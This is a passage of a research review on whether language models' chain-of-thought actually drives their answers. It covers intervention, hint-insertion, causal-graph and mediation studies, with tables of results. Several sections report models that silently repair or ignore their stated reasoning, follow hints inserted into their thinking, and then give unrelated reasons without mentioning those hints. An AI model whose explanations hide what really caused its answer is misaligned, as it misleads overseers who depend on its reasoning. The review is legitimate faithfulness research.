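All three models recovered more often from the large error, but only GPT-4 usually explained how it recovered. Claude 3 Opus recovered nearly as often as GPT-4 but almost never explained how. This difference would not have been visible from the final answers alone.

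Yee and colleagues also added typing errors by replacing ten characters in the text before the wrong number. This raised Claude 3 Opus's recovery rate on GSM8K from 69.6% to 98.6%, and almost all the recoveries were silent. The typing errors didn't show which number was wrong, so they probably made the model rely less on the text as a whole.

Even an explicit self-correction is hard to interpret. Suppose the model reads "6 × 20 = 206" and writes "Wait, that should be 120." It may have found the mistake by checking the step against the question. Its answer may also have already been fixed at 187 before the edit, in which case the correction leads back to that answer. The text would be the same either way. The second possibility is serious because Cox and colleagues could often predict a model's answer from its internal activations before it had written any reasoning.

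Another experiment by Yee and colleagues gives some evidence that GPT-4 checks the reasoning text for errors. Depending on the dataset, the model recovered from 95–99% of errors in copying a number that had appeared correctly earlier. It recovered from 74–79% of errors in a new calculation, but from only 26–54% when the wrong result appeared twice. If the model had settled on its answer from the start, it should have recovered about equally often in all three cases. Instead, it recovered more often when the text contained more evidence of the error. However, the three conditions altered different numbers, so they may also have differed in difficulty.

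Sometimes a model corrects only part of an error. In one problem, Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. Yee and colleagues changed Samantha's $125 to $123 in two places. GPT-4 calculated from the wrong figure that Daisy has $173, but then added 100, 125 and 173 to get $398. The right total is $400, and following the altered text throughout would have given $396. The three-way scheme would count this as error propagation, although the model had restored Samantha's $125 in the final sum without comment.

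Reasoning texts that led to wrong answers would provide a sharper test, because an experimenter could correct the faulty step and let the model continue. A model that checks its steps should continue from the correction and reach the right answer, whereas a model that repairs its text to fit an answer it has already computed should return to its original mistake. Both studies started only from correct answers, so they excluded these cases.

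### Editing the thinking of reasoning models

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited the thinking itself in nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They cut each model's text at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, applied one of seven edits and sampled eight continuations. With 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems, this came to 2.9 million continuations. The table gives the recovery rates in percent for four of the models on mathematics, with the edit at the 10% point.

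| Edit | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | EXAONE-Deep-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step from another model | 85.1 | 99.0 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| Rewording of the whole text so far | 79.1 | 81.3 | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| Random characters | 80.2 | 98.8 | 99.6 | 98.5 |
| Unrelated Wikipedia paragraph | 73.0 | 98.0 | 93.2 | 84.7 |
| Wrong step | 81.6 | 98.8 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| False mathematical fact | 82.9 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 99.6 |
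| Opening of an unrelated chain of thought | 82.5 | 91.8 | 48.7 | 96.6 |

The three larger models almost always recovered from a wrong step or a false fact. In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number that is 12 less than nine times the original. The false fact inserted there was a made-up rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9. The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the wording of the problem.

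These rates are weak evidence about harder problems, because von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all nine models had solved. A problem that a 1.5-billion-parameter model can solve is easy for a much larger one, and from Jia and Mu's results we would expect high recovery on easy problems.

The harmless edits are the most useful part of the design. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost nearly as many correct answers when given a correct step from another model as when given a wrong step, so most of the losses after a wrong step cannot be due to the mistake. For the 14-billion-parameter model, rewording correct reasoning did far more damage than adding an error. GPT-5.1 judged that the rewording preserved the reasoning in 93 of 100 sampled mathematics texts, so lost content probably does not explain most of the damage.

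After rewording, the models expressed doubt in 7.6% of the sentences that followed, compared with 15.3% in unedited texts. At the 10% point, rewording also shortened the reasoning of several models by about 60%. The style of a text can therefore affect the answer by changing how long the model reasons and checks its work. Lanham and colleagues' rewording test showed little effect of this kind, but their model wrote only about four sentences per question, so there was much less checking to reduce.

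von Recum and colleagues see expressions of doubt as central to recovery and tested this by adding the word "Wait" after each edit. On the logic problems, with the edit at the 10% point, this raised the share of problems with at least five right answers out of eight by 20.5 points after an unrelated opening, but by only 0.9 points after a wrong step. Most models already recovered from wrong steps, so there was not much to gain. Still, the result is good evidence that doubt helps a model return from a digression and weak evidence that it helps correct errors.

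They also had one model continue another's edited text. QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% of problems when it continued the 1.5-billion-parameter model's text. The smaller model recovered on 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's text, barely more than the 65.3% with its own text. Recovery thus depended much more on which model continued than on whose text it was given, as expected if recovery mostly reflects a model's ability to solve the problem.

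QwQ-32B usually recovered from a wrong step without starting over. The wrong step made its reasoning 16% longer on average. The edits came halfway through the text on average, so a complete restart would probably have added closer to 50%.

### Inserting hints and whole arguments

Models are much easier to influence when they have nothing to check an insertion against. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein for the list of scientists. The researchers inserted a hint into the model's thinking to leave that item out. "Plausible" hints gave a mild reason, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. "Extreme" hints gave hatred of humans as the reason.

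The experiment produced 45,000 responses, 15,000 of them without a hint. The table shows the percentage of lists that still contained the expected item.

| Model | No hint | Plausible hint | Extreme hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 43.6 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 13.9 | 7.8 |

The hints in the thinking section had large causal effects, but they were closer to commands than to steps in an argument. One ended with "NO Einstein." The experiment therefore shows that the models obey an instruction in their own thinking, but not that their ordinary reasoning determines their lists. Leaving Einstein out also does not contradict the request, whereas a false step in a mathematics problem conflicts with the numbers in the question.

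Hao and colleagues then asked the models why they had left the item out. The models acknowledged the inserted reason in 1.0% to 17.9% of their explanations after extreme hints, depending on the model, and in 14.2% to 70.9% after plausible hints. In many of the other explanations, they gave unrelated reasons, such as wanting to cover diverse fields. The researchers asked this question about all 30,000 responses produced with a hint, apparently including those that still contained the item. This would make the rates look too low, particularly for DeepSeek-R1, whose lists often kept the item. Even so, inserted text can clearly change an answer without the model mentioning that text when asked to explain.

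*RFEval* inserts a complete argument for a wrong answer at the start of the thinking. OpenAI's o3 wrote the arguments for 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code, law and the review of scientific papers. The benchmark compares the outputs of 12 open reasoning models with and without the insertion, and counts only cases where the argument opposes the model's original position. A model passes if the insertion changes its reasoning or answer, and if each output is either consistent or explains any change of position.

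Overall, 50.3% of cases passed. Qwen3-32B had the highest pass rate, 73.3%, and Magistral Small the lowest, 26.1%. The average was 24.2% for code and 28.1% for mathematics, but 70.2% for legal decisions.

*RFEval* calls the remaining 49.7% "unfaithful", which is questionable. Under the published formula, a model that names the flaw in the inserted argument and returns to its original answer (self-correction, in Jia and Mu's terms) fails, because neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed position. A model that silently returns to its original answer (bypass) also fails. Models usually pass by following the wrong argument coherently to a wrong answer. Low scores in mathematics and code may therefore partly reflect how easily models can detect errors there.

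Where the failures occurred is more informative than how many there were. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Magistral Small often departed from the inserted argument immediately, taking a different position without explaining why. They may have rejected the argument because they had not written it. In the Qwen models and those trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the explanation or answer more often failed to follow from the new reasoning the model wrote after the insertion. These later failures are stronger evidence that the reasoning text doesn't determine what follows, because the model had written that reasoning itself.

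*RFEval* also compared versions of the same model with different training. Adding reinforcement learning after training on worked examples lowered the pass rate from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. *RFEval* attributes the drops to reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers without rewarding coherent reasoning. But rewarding correct answers could also teach a model to abandon wrong arguments, which would lower the pass rate too. Counting how many of the additional failures ended in the right answer would help separate the two explanations.

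## Testing an explicit causal model of question, reasoning and answer

Some researchers begin with a causal model of how the answer depends on the question and the reasoning, then check whether a language model behaves as the causal model predicts. The prediction may be only that a certain change should affect the answer, or it may be the exact new answer. In other experiments, researchers often alter the reasoning text first and interpret the result afterwards.

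Bao and colleagues make the simpler kind of prediction. Their graph has arrows between the instruction, the reasoning text and the answer, and they test the two arrows that point to the answer. Each arrow may be present or absent, which gives four possible graphs. The last column shows how often they found each graph among 24 combinations of four models and six tasks.

| Graph type | Reasoning affects answer | Instruction affects answer | Bao and colleagues' interpretation | Combinations |
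|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Yes | No | The model reasons its way to the answer | 4 |
| Common cause | No | Yes | The text explains an answer the model already favours | 5 |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes | A mixture of reasoning and explaining | 10 |
| Isolation | No | No | The answer comes straight from the question, or is random | 5 |

To test the arrow from the reasoning to the answer, they keep the instruction and replace the model's reasoning. One replacement is a correct solution, which was available for four of the six tasks. The other is a randomized version of the model's reasoning, with new digits in the mathematical tasks and the last third of the statements negated in the logic tasks.

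They test the arrow from the instruction to the answer by keeping the reasoning fixed and changing the prompt around the question. In one version, GPT-4 rewords the instruction, for example by asking the model to solve the problem as a detective instead of a maths teacher. In the other, they add a remark that the user thinks a particular wrong answer is correct.

The baseline for each result is a run in which the model receives its own unaltered reasoning and answers again. This is better than using the original run, because putting the reasoning back can itself change the answers. On six-digit additions, doing so raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 67.4% to 78.2%.

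### The results for GPT-3.5

The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy in percent. ProofWriter, FOLIO and LogiQA are sets of logic problems. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the first row.

| Condition | Addition | Multiplication | GSM8K | ProofWriter | FOLIO | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reasoning, original instruction | 78.2 | 45.4 | 74.2 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 48.0 |
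| Correct reasoning | 76.8 | 63.8* | 100.0* | 77.7* | – | – |
| Randomized reasoning | 76.4 | 0.0* | 1.8* | 42.7* | 49.5* | 44.0* |
| Reworded instruction | 53.2* | 48.8 | 74.2 | 51.7 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
| Biased instruction | 22.8* | 41.2 | 74.6 | 50.3* | 56.3 | 43.3* |
| Graph type | Common cause | Full connection | Causal chain | Full connection | Causal chain | Full connection |

On GSM8K, the answer depends almost entirely on the reasoning text and hardly at all on the instruction, so the causal graph is a chain. However, GSM8K's reference solutions contain the final number, so the model could reach 100% accuracy by copying it. In multiplication, the correct text lists only the partial products, and the model often makes mistakes when adding them. The effect of correct reasoning therefore depends partly on how much of the calculation the model still has to do.

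Addition shows the opposite pattern. Correct or randomized reasoning made little difference to accuracy, but the biased instruction lowered it from 78.2% to 22.8% even though the reasoning text stayed the same. GPT-3.5 can evidently add without written reasoning, since it solved 96.2% of these sums when it answered directly. In 64.8% of its responses with reasoning, the steps were wrong but the answer was right.

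The biased instruction named a specific wrong sum, made by changing a digit of the correct one. Bao and colleagues scored only accuracy, so their figures don't show how many of the new errors matched that wrong sum.

If the answer does not depend on the reasoning, correct answers should follow wrong steps, or wrong answers correct steps, more often. This gives a separate check on the graphs. Such mismatches occurred in 64.8% of GPT-3.5's additions and 74.4% of GPT-4's, the highest rates for either model. But addition is the only task on which these two models have the common-cause graph, so the high rates may come from the task itself. The rates fit the other graph types less well. GPT-4's rate was higher on multiplication (17.8%), where the graph is a chain, than on ProofWriter (6.0%), where it is a full connection.

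### How a significance test becomes an arrow

Bao and colleagues draw an arrow when McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.01. The test uses only the questions on which the model goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The p-value is the probability that fair coin flips would split those questions at least as unevenly. If ten answers become wrong and none become right, the exact p-value is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002. If five become wrong and none become right, it is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06.

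If the result is not significant, they leave the arrow out. This is the weakest part of the method, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. The biased instruction lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 1.7 points on ProofWriter and by 2.5 points on FOLIO, but only the smaller drop is significant. ProofWriter has 600 questions, so its drop is a net loss of ten answers. FOLIO has 204, so its drop is a net loss of five, which is too few to be significant at this threshold. The exact test requires at least eight changes in one direction, which is 1.3 points on ProofWriter and 3.9 on FOLIO.

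Bao and colleagues also ran more tests on ProofWriter than on FOLIO. They repeated both changes of instruction with the correct reasoning held fixed, and the biased instruction lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 13.2 points. They could not run this comparison on FOLIO because they had no correct reasoning for it. GPT-3.5's causal chain on FOLIO may therefore reflect a smaller and less thorough test. With enough questions, however, nearly every combination would probably be classed as a full connection, because even tiny effects become statistically significant.

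Scoring only accuracy also misses changes from one wrong answer to another, which matters most when a model is usually wrong. Llama 2 7B got one of 500 multiplications right, so randomizing its reasoning could lower its score by only one answer. Its causal graph for multiplication was classified as isolation, but its wrong products might have changed every time the reasoning did.

The results also depend on how the reasoning is altered. In the logic tasks, Bao and colleagues first tried negating statements at the beginning or in the middle of the text, which had no significant effect, so they negated the last third instead. They also tried reordering the steps and mixing up names, but dropped both because the model usually started a new line of reasoning. In these tasks, an arrow from the reasoning to the answer therefore means that the end of the text affects the answer, and the end is where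 a model is most likely to state its conclusion.

None of the treatments changes the question, so a missing arrow from the instruction doesn't show that all information from the question reaches the answer through the reasoning. On GSM8K, randomizing the digits in GPT-4's reasoning lowered its accuracy only from 94.8% to 93.2%, so the model presumably worked out most answers from the question. Its graph is still a causal chain, because correct reasoning raised its accuracy to 100%. GPT-3.5 has the same graph on GSM8K, although randomized reasoning lowered its accuracy by 72 points.

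*Correlation or Causation*, a follow-up from the same group, shows how much the graphs depend on the treatments. It keeps the randomized reasoning and the biased instruction but drops the other two treatments. Seven of the 24 graphs change as a result, giving six chains instead of four, six common causes instead of five, four full connections instead of ten, and eight isolations instead of five. Removing the comparisons with correct reasoning from the original results is enough to produce all seven changes. The graph for GPT-4 on GSM8K, for example, changes from a chain to isolation.

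The original paper marks a 4.2-point drop in GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiplication as not significant, while the follow-up marks the same drop as significant. If the two papers agreed, an eighth graph would have changed. The effect sizes are therefore more informative than the labels.

### Worked examples and training

Bao and colleagues also asked whether worked examples or further training bring a model closer to the causal chain. Giving GPT-3.5 two, four or eight worked examples raised the average effect of the reasoning on its accuracy from 20.8 points to between 22.7 and 25.1, and lowered the average effect of the instruction from 12.2 points to between 4.9 and 6.5. The researchers concluded that examples strengthen the causal structure.

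The fall in the instruction's effect comes entirely from addition, where the effect dropped from 40.8 points to between 4.4 and 10.4 when examples were added. Across the other five tasks, the mean effect rose from 3.7 points to between 4.4 and 6.4. Examples did not increase the number of causal chains, which was two without them and two, one and two in the three conditions with them. There is reasonable evidence that examples make the answer depend more on the reasoning, but the evidence that they make it depend less on the instruction is limited to one task.

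To test the effect of training, they compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, the model after fine-tuning on example responses, and the fine-tuned model after further training on preferences between pairs of responses. The average effect of the reasoning fell from 20.4 points to 17.9 and then 13.8. The effect of the instruction rose from 11.1 points to 15.6, then fell to 6.6. But accuracy on multiplication also fell, from 17.6% to 5.2% and then 1.0%, so the later versions gave fewer correct answers that could become wrong.

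*Correlation or Causation* tries to correct for this by dividing each effect by the largest effect possible. A fall from 90% to zero and a fall from 70% to zero then both count as 100%. On this scale, the effect of the reasoning still declines, from 39.9% to 32.4% and then 30.1%. The effect of the instruction is 36.9% for the base model and 19.7% after preference training.

The second comparison is misleading because of the addition task. The base model solved one of 500 additions and got that one wrong under the biased instruction, which counts as an effect of 100%. The preference-trained model solved none, which counts as an effect of zero. Excluding addition, the average effects are almost equal, at 24.3% and 23.7%, so there is little evidence that preference training made the answers less dependent on the instruction.

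The follow-up's main result is that reasoning models showed the causal chain in 63% of combinations, compared with 30% for ordinary models. Part of that gap probably comes from including weak older models such as Llama 2 7B, which never showed the chain. A fairer comparison uses three models built on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base. An ordinary instruction-tuned version and a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs each showed the chain on three of six tasks, while QwQ-32B, trained mainly by reinforcement learning, showed it on five.

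In a more controlled test, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The number of tasks that formed chains rose from one to four out of six, but the average relative effect of the reasoning fell slightly, from 61.2% to 58.7%. The three new chains appeared because the biased instruction no longer had a significant effect on those tasks. In one case, its effect fell only from 3.1% to 1.9%. On addition, the instruction's effect rose from 7.2% to 20.4%. Training made the model less likely to follow a wrong suggestion on most tasks, but it did not make the answers more dependent on the reasoning.

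For reasoning models, the follow-up treats the thinking and the visible solution after it as separate variables. Randomizing DeepSeek-R1's visible solution to multiplications lowered accuracy from 99.0% to 65.2%, while randomizing its thinking lowered it only to 98.8%. The visible solution stayed intact in the second case, so the test does not measure any influence the thinking has through that solution. It shows only that the model did not need to use its thinking again once it had a good solution.

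### Predicting the new answer

A graph with three variables predicts whether the answer should change, but not what the new answer should be. Tan makes a more demanding prediction by turning each reasoning text into its own causal model, in which the numbers are the variables and the calculations determine how they depend on each other. In the raspberry problem, changing 120 to 206 changes the predicted answer to 273.

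Tan selected 27 GSM8K problems for which three models had all written flawless solutions. Tan changed one number at a time and tried up to ten replacement values for each, which gave 1,323 to 1,403 interventions per model. If the number came from the question, Tan changed it there and the model wrote a new solution. If the model had calculated the number, Tan changed it in the reasoning, cut the text off after the sentence containing it and let the model continue. An intervention succeeded if the model gave exactly the predicted answer. All figures in the table are percentages.

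| Model | Accuracy on GSM8K | Success, numbers from the question | Success, calculated numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77.4 | 94.8 | 60.3 |
| Cohere Command | 31.7 | 66.5 | 66.3 |
| PaLM Bison | 65.9 | 81.1 | 80.3 |

The last column is strong evidence that the models often calculated with the altered numbers in the way the reasoning text described. Its figures would be close to zero if the models had ignored those numbers, and models that were merely confused by the change would rarely answer exactly 273. A flip rate could not provide this evidence, because it would count an answer of 190 the same as an answer of 273.

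*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) builds this distinction into its scoring for both edited text and altered activations, recording whether the model gives the implied answer, gives some other new answer or keeps its original one. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes two further safeguards, discarding any edit whose predicted effect is ambiguous and making sure the edited step does not reveal the expected answer. If the step did reveal it, a model could score well by copying it.

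When the model does not give the predicted answer, the cause is harder to identify. Command failed to give the predicted answer about a third of the time even when the change was in the question and it could write a fresh solution, so its failures with calculated numbers may be mostly ordinary arithmetic mistakes. GPT-3.5 handled changed questions almost perfectly, so its 60.3% must have another explanation. Tan found that it often ignored the altered number and sometimes corrected it. In one problem, four bottles of water cost $8, and Tan changed the price per bottle in the text from $2 to $49. GPT-3.5 wrote that there seemed to be a mistake, restored the $2 and gave the right total of $13 instead of the $107 that follows from the altered text.

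GPT-3.5 had to read the $49 to detect that it was wrong, so the 60.3% understates how often the model took account of the altered number. The figure is also an average over problems with very different success rates. For calculated numbers, GPT-3.5's success rate was 0% on two problems and 100% on two others.

Tan suggests that language models may do better on these problems partly because they follow the causal models in their texts more closely. PaLM Bison and Command fit this idea, but GPT-3.5, the most accurate of the three, had the lowest success rate for calculated numbers. Three models and 27 easy problems are too few to show whether Tan is right.

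A study can present a causal model without being causal. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT*, also draw a graph of the reasoning steps and define their effects in the notation of interventions. But to calculate an effect, they have a language model rate the impact of a step out of 100. They never change the step, so the ratings are only a model's assessment of the argument's coherence. *Project Ariadne* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, does define a real intervention, which replaces one step with a contradictory one and reruns the agent from that point.

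### Answers that follow from a fixed rule

Tan needed a separate causal model for every reasoning text. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, avoid this by having the language model fill in a fixed structure before it answers. A simple rule then determines the correct answer for any version of the structure. They used four tasks:

- Grading a chemistry answer with a checklist, where the grade is the number of items marked true.
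- Checking a claim with a list of yes-or-no questions that together determine the verdict.
- Checking a statement about a table with a formal query that comes out true or false.
- Predicting the output of a short program from a trace, which lists the value of each variable after each line.

In one program, the input is 3, the first line adds 1 to get y = 4, and the second returns twice y, so the output is 8. If the experimenter changes the trace to y = 7, the output should be 14.

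The researchers altered the structure if the model had filled it in correctly, and replaced it with the correct one if the model had made a mistake. They put the new structure into the model's own reply, followed by a cue such as "Final grade:", so that the model could write only the answer. The model therefore could not write out self-corrections like those Tan observed.

They tested 12 models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters and turned off the reasoning mode of those that had one. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the answer agreed with the structure before the change, after it, and both times. Each figure is the mean of the published results for the 12 models.

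| Task | Consistent before | Consistent after | Consistent both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 63 | 58 | 46 |
| Fact-checking | 70 | 55 | 46 |
| Table statements | 29 | 48 | 22 |
| Program output | 46 | 30 | 23 |

Consistency before the change is weak evidence that the model used the structure, because it could have worked out the same answer directly from the input. Consistency after the change is better evidence, because the new structure usually implies a different answer. However, fact-checking and table statements have only two possible answers, so any change of answer matches the prediction. Grades and program outputs give a stricter test because they have more possible values.

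Somov and colleagues measure fragility by subtracting the last column from the first. The difference is roughly 20 points on three of the tasks, and they conclude that apparent faithfulness often breaks down after an intervention. But the last column can never exceed the first, so a gap can appear even if the change does no harm. For example, Qwen-3 32B was consistent in 85% of chemistry cases before the change and 86% after it, but in only 75% both times, which gives a gap of 10 points.

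Comparing the first two columns gives a more varied picture. Consistency fell clearly for fact-checking and program output, fell slightly for chemistry grading and rose for table statements. One of their chemistry examples shows how it can rise. Qwen-3 8B marked four checklist items as true but gave a grade of 6. After the researchers inserted the correct checklist, which had two true items, it gave a grade of 2. (They describe the 6 as following from the first checklist, but by their own rule that grade should have been 4.)

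For program output, consistency fell most in Qwen3-235B, the largest and most capable model tested, from 74% of cases before the change to 17% after it. In Llama-3.1 70B, it fell from 60% to 47%. Somov and colleagues suggest that models good at code calculate the output from the program itself, which is still in the input. In the example, such a model would still answer 8. This is the same silent bypass that Jia and Mu saw in arithmetic, and it likewise doesn't show that the model ignored the trace before anyone changed it.

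Models followed alterations of correct structures more often than corrections of wrong ones. Somov and colleagues infer that an answer is easier to disturb than to repair. But the two groups contain different questions, because only questions the model had handled badly needed a correction. Some of the difference may come from those questions being harder.

A model may also fail to follow a changed structure because it cannot apply the rule. To test this, the researchers had eight of the models pass the structure to a software tool that applied the rule for them. In most cases, the gap between how often a model was consistent before the change and how often it was consistent both before and after then fell below 3 points. The researchers take this as evidence that much of the original gap arose because models had difficulty applying the rule, although for program output they attribute the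 gap to the model bypassing the trace.

The tool test cannot separate these explanations because it removes both obstacles. The model only has to copy the changed structure into the tool, which then determines the answer. Asking the model to apply the rule with the original input hidden would show whether it can. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because the paper reports the gap without the tool for Qwen-3 8B on fact-checking as 63 points in this comparison but 41 points in the main results.

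The effect of instructions is better evidence that models can follow a changed structure but often use the original input instead. The strongest prompt warned that someone might have altered the structure and told the model to treat it as the ultimate truth. On fact-checking, consistency after the change then rose from 60% to 84% for Qwen-3 32B and from 57% to 73% for Qwen-3 14B. Somov and colleagues describe the benefit of stronger instructions as limited, based mainly on mixed results from two 8-billion-parameter models, but the benefit on fact-checking was considerable for these two larger Qwen-3 models.

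Qwen3-235B seems to be an exception, probably because of a formatting problem. With the strongest instruction, its fact-checking accuracy fell to zero even though there are only two possible verdicts, so the scoring program most likely could not read its answers. Unreadable answers count as inconsistent, which can make a model appear to ignore the structure.

Finally, the researchers trained two models to prefer answers that follow a changed structure over answers that stick to the original. For Qwen-3 8B, the share of chemistry cases that were consistent both before and after the change rose from 52% to 73%. On fact-checking, its consistency before the change rose from 72% to 93%, but the share consistent both times went from 31% to 29%. Training on that task made the model's answers match its own checklist more often, but did not make it better at following a changed one.

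## How much of an effect passes through the reasoning text

Somov and colleagues changed a checklist or a program trace but kept the question the same. Changing the question or adding a hint to it usually changes the model's reasoning too, so the change can affect the answer both through the reasoning and directly. Causal mediation analysis separates these two effects by giving the model mismatched pairs, such as the new question with the reasoning it wrote for the old one.

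Studies of mediation often write x for the question and R for the reasoning, where Bao and colleagues wrote Z and X. Y(x, R(x′)) is then the answer to question x given the reasoning the model wrote for question x′. When the question changes from x₀ to x₁, Pearl's total effect compares the average of Y(x₁, R(x₁)) with a baseline, the average of Y(x₀, R(x₀)). The direct effect compares the average of Y(x₁, R(x₀)) with the same baseline, and the indirect effect compares the average of Y(x₀, R(x₁)) with it.

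In this example, x₀ is the raspberry question, x₁ is the same question with the added remark that a friend counted 197, and Y is the probability that the model answers 197. The four probabilities in the table are invented.

| | Reasoning written without the remark | Reasoning written with the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Question without the remark | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Question with the remark | 0.20 | 0.70 |

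The total effect is 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65, the direct effect is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15, and the indirect effect is 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30. The direct and indirect effects add up to only 0.45. The other 0.20 arises because the remark and the reasoning strengthen each other, perhaps because a false sum that ends in 197 is more convincing when the question contains the same number. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, a paper on statistical methods, calls this part the mediated interaction and calculates it as

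Y(x₁, R(x₁)) − Y(x₀, R(x₁)) − Y(x₁, R(x₀)) + Y(x₀, R(x₀)),

which here is 0.70 − 0.35 − 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.20.

The share of the effect that passes through the reasoning therefore depends on how one counts the interaction. Putting the hinted reasoning after the plain question raises the probability by 0.30, which is 46% of the total effect. Removing the hinted reasoning from the hinted question lowers the probability from 0.70 to 0.20, which is 77% of the total effect. Both figures are correct, so a mediated share means little unless the study states which comparison it made.

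If the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, the share of the total effect that passes through the reasoning text isn't meaningful. In Pearl's example, a birth-control pill may cause thrombosis directly but also prevents pregnancies, which raise the risk of thrombosis. The pill could have almost no total effect on thrombosis even if both effects were large.

### Altered questions

Paul and colleagues made an early attempt to measure both routes in language models. GPT-4 wrote altered versions of questions from three datasets, and the researchers removed invalid or poor ones by hand. They then used the prompt "Let's think step by step" to have the models write reasoning for the original and altered questions.

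The researchers calculate each effect as accuracy for the original pair minus accuracy for a mismatched pair, so a positive effect means that accuracy fell for the mismatched pair. They take a high direct effect to mean that the model relies on the question. This interpretation is valid only if they score the answer to the altered question against the correct answer to the original one.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 read reasoning they had written themselves. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

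| Task | ChatGPT, indirect | ChatGPT, direct | GPT-4, indirect | GPT-4, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 15.3 | 9.1 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| GSM8K | 56.3 | 1.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Questions about causes | 21.1 | 27.4 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

On GSM8K, ChatGPT followed the reasoning almost regardless of the question, while GPT-4 was more sensitive to the question. Paul and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 often treated the swapped reasoning as incorrect and then wrote correct steps. Its 21.0 points therefore measure only how often it followed reasoning that contradicted the question. They don't report total effects, so we can't convert these figures into shares of the total effect.

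For a wider comparison, Paul and colleagues gave reasoning written by GPT-4 to 12 models, counting one twice because they tested it with and without worked examples. They kept the question the same, replaced one GPT-4 text with another, and measured the loss of accuracy. They call the results controlled effects, but Pearl argues that an indirect effect has no controlled version, because holding variables at chosen values cannot block the direct route.

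On GSM8K, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception was Llama 2 7B Chat, with an indirect effect of 1.4 points and a direct effect of 36.7. Many of the models tested were small and would solve few of the problems on their own, so much of their accuracy probably came from GPT-4's text.

Paul and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may discourage models from using their reasoning. Llama 2 7B Chat fits this idea, but ChatGPT and Stable Vicuna, which also had such training, do not. On GSM8K, the indirect and direct effects were 57.8 and 16.6 points for ChatGPT, and 45.1 and 2.4 points for Stable Vicuna.

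The split between direct and indirect effects also depends on which model wrote the reasoning. On StrategyQA, ChatGPT's indirect effect was larger than its direct effect when it read its own reasoning (15.3 against 9.1 points), but smaller when it read GPT-4's (2.6 against 13.6). Results from another model's reasoning are therefore a poor guide to how a model uses its own.

The indirect effect also shrank on longer problems. For ChatGPT, it fell from 65.6 points on problems with two reasoning steps to 25 points on problems with seven. Paul and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning is less faithful. But models usually solve fewer long problems to begin with, which limits how much accuracy they can lose.

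Paul and colleagues then tried to strengthen the indirect effect by training. Their method, FRODO, uses two small models. The first learns to write reasoning by preferring correct reasoning to reasoning that is irrelevant or leads to a different answer. The second learns to give the correct answer after correct reasoning and a different answer after reasoning that leads to one. The correct reasoning used in training came from GPT-3.

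With answering models of 3 billion parameters, FRODO raised the indirect effect on StrategyQA from 32.2 points under ordinary training on reasoning texts to 39.9. On QuaRel, a set of questions about simple physical relationships, the effect rose from 29.2 to 31.2. Most of the gain came from the training on misleading reasoning, since without it the effect was 34.6 points on StrategyQA and 28.7 on QuaRel. FRODO also raised StrategyQA accuracy from 65.1% to 82.1%.

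These gains are good evidence that training can make answers depend more on the reasoning. But the training directly aimed at this, and a model that follows whatever text it receives will also follow false reasoning. FRODO also differs from ordinary chain of thought because one model writes the reasoning and another answers, so only text passes between them.

### Hints that the model does not mention

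A hint is a convenient change to study because it points to a known answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added misleading cues to prompts, such as a suggested answer or a pattern in the answers to the worked examples. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the models never mentioned the cues in their reasoning.

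Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, extended the test to reasoning models. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions: an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, a visual pattern, an answer in the question's metadata, information about the automatic grader, and an answer obtained without permission. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

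Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions, using hints that always pointed to a wrong option. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the difference.

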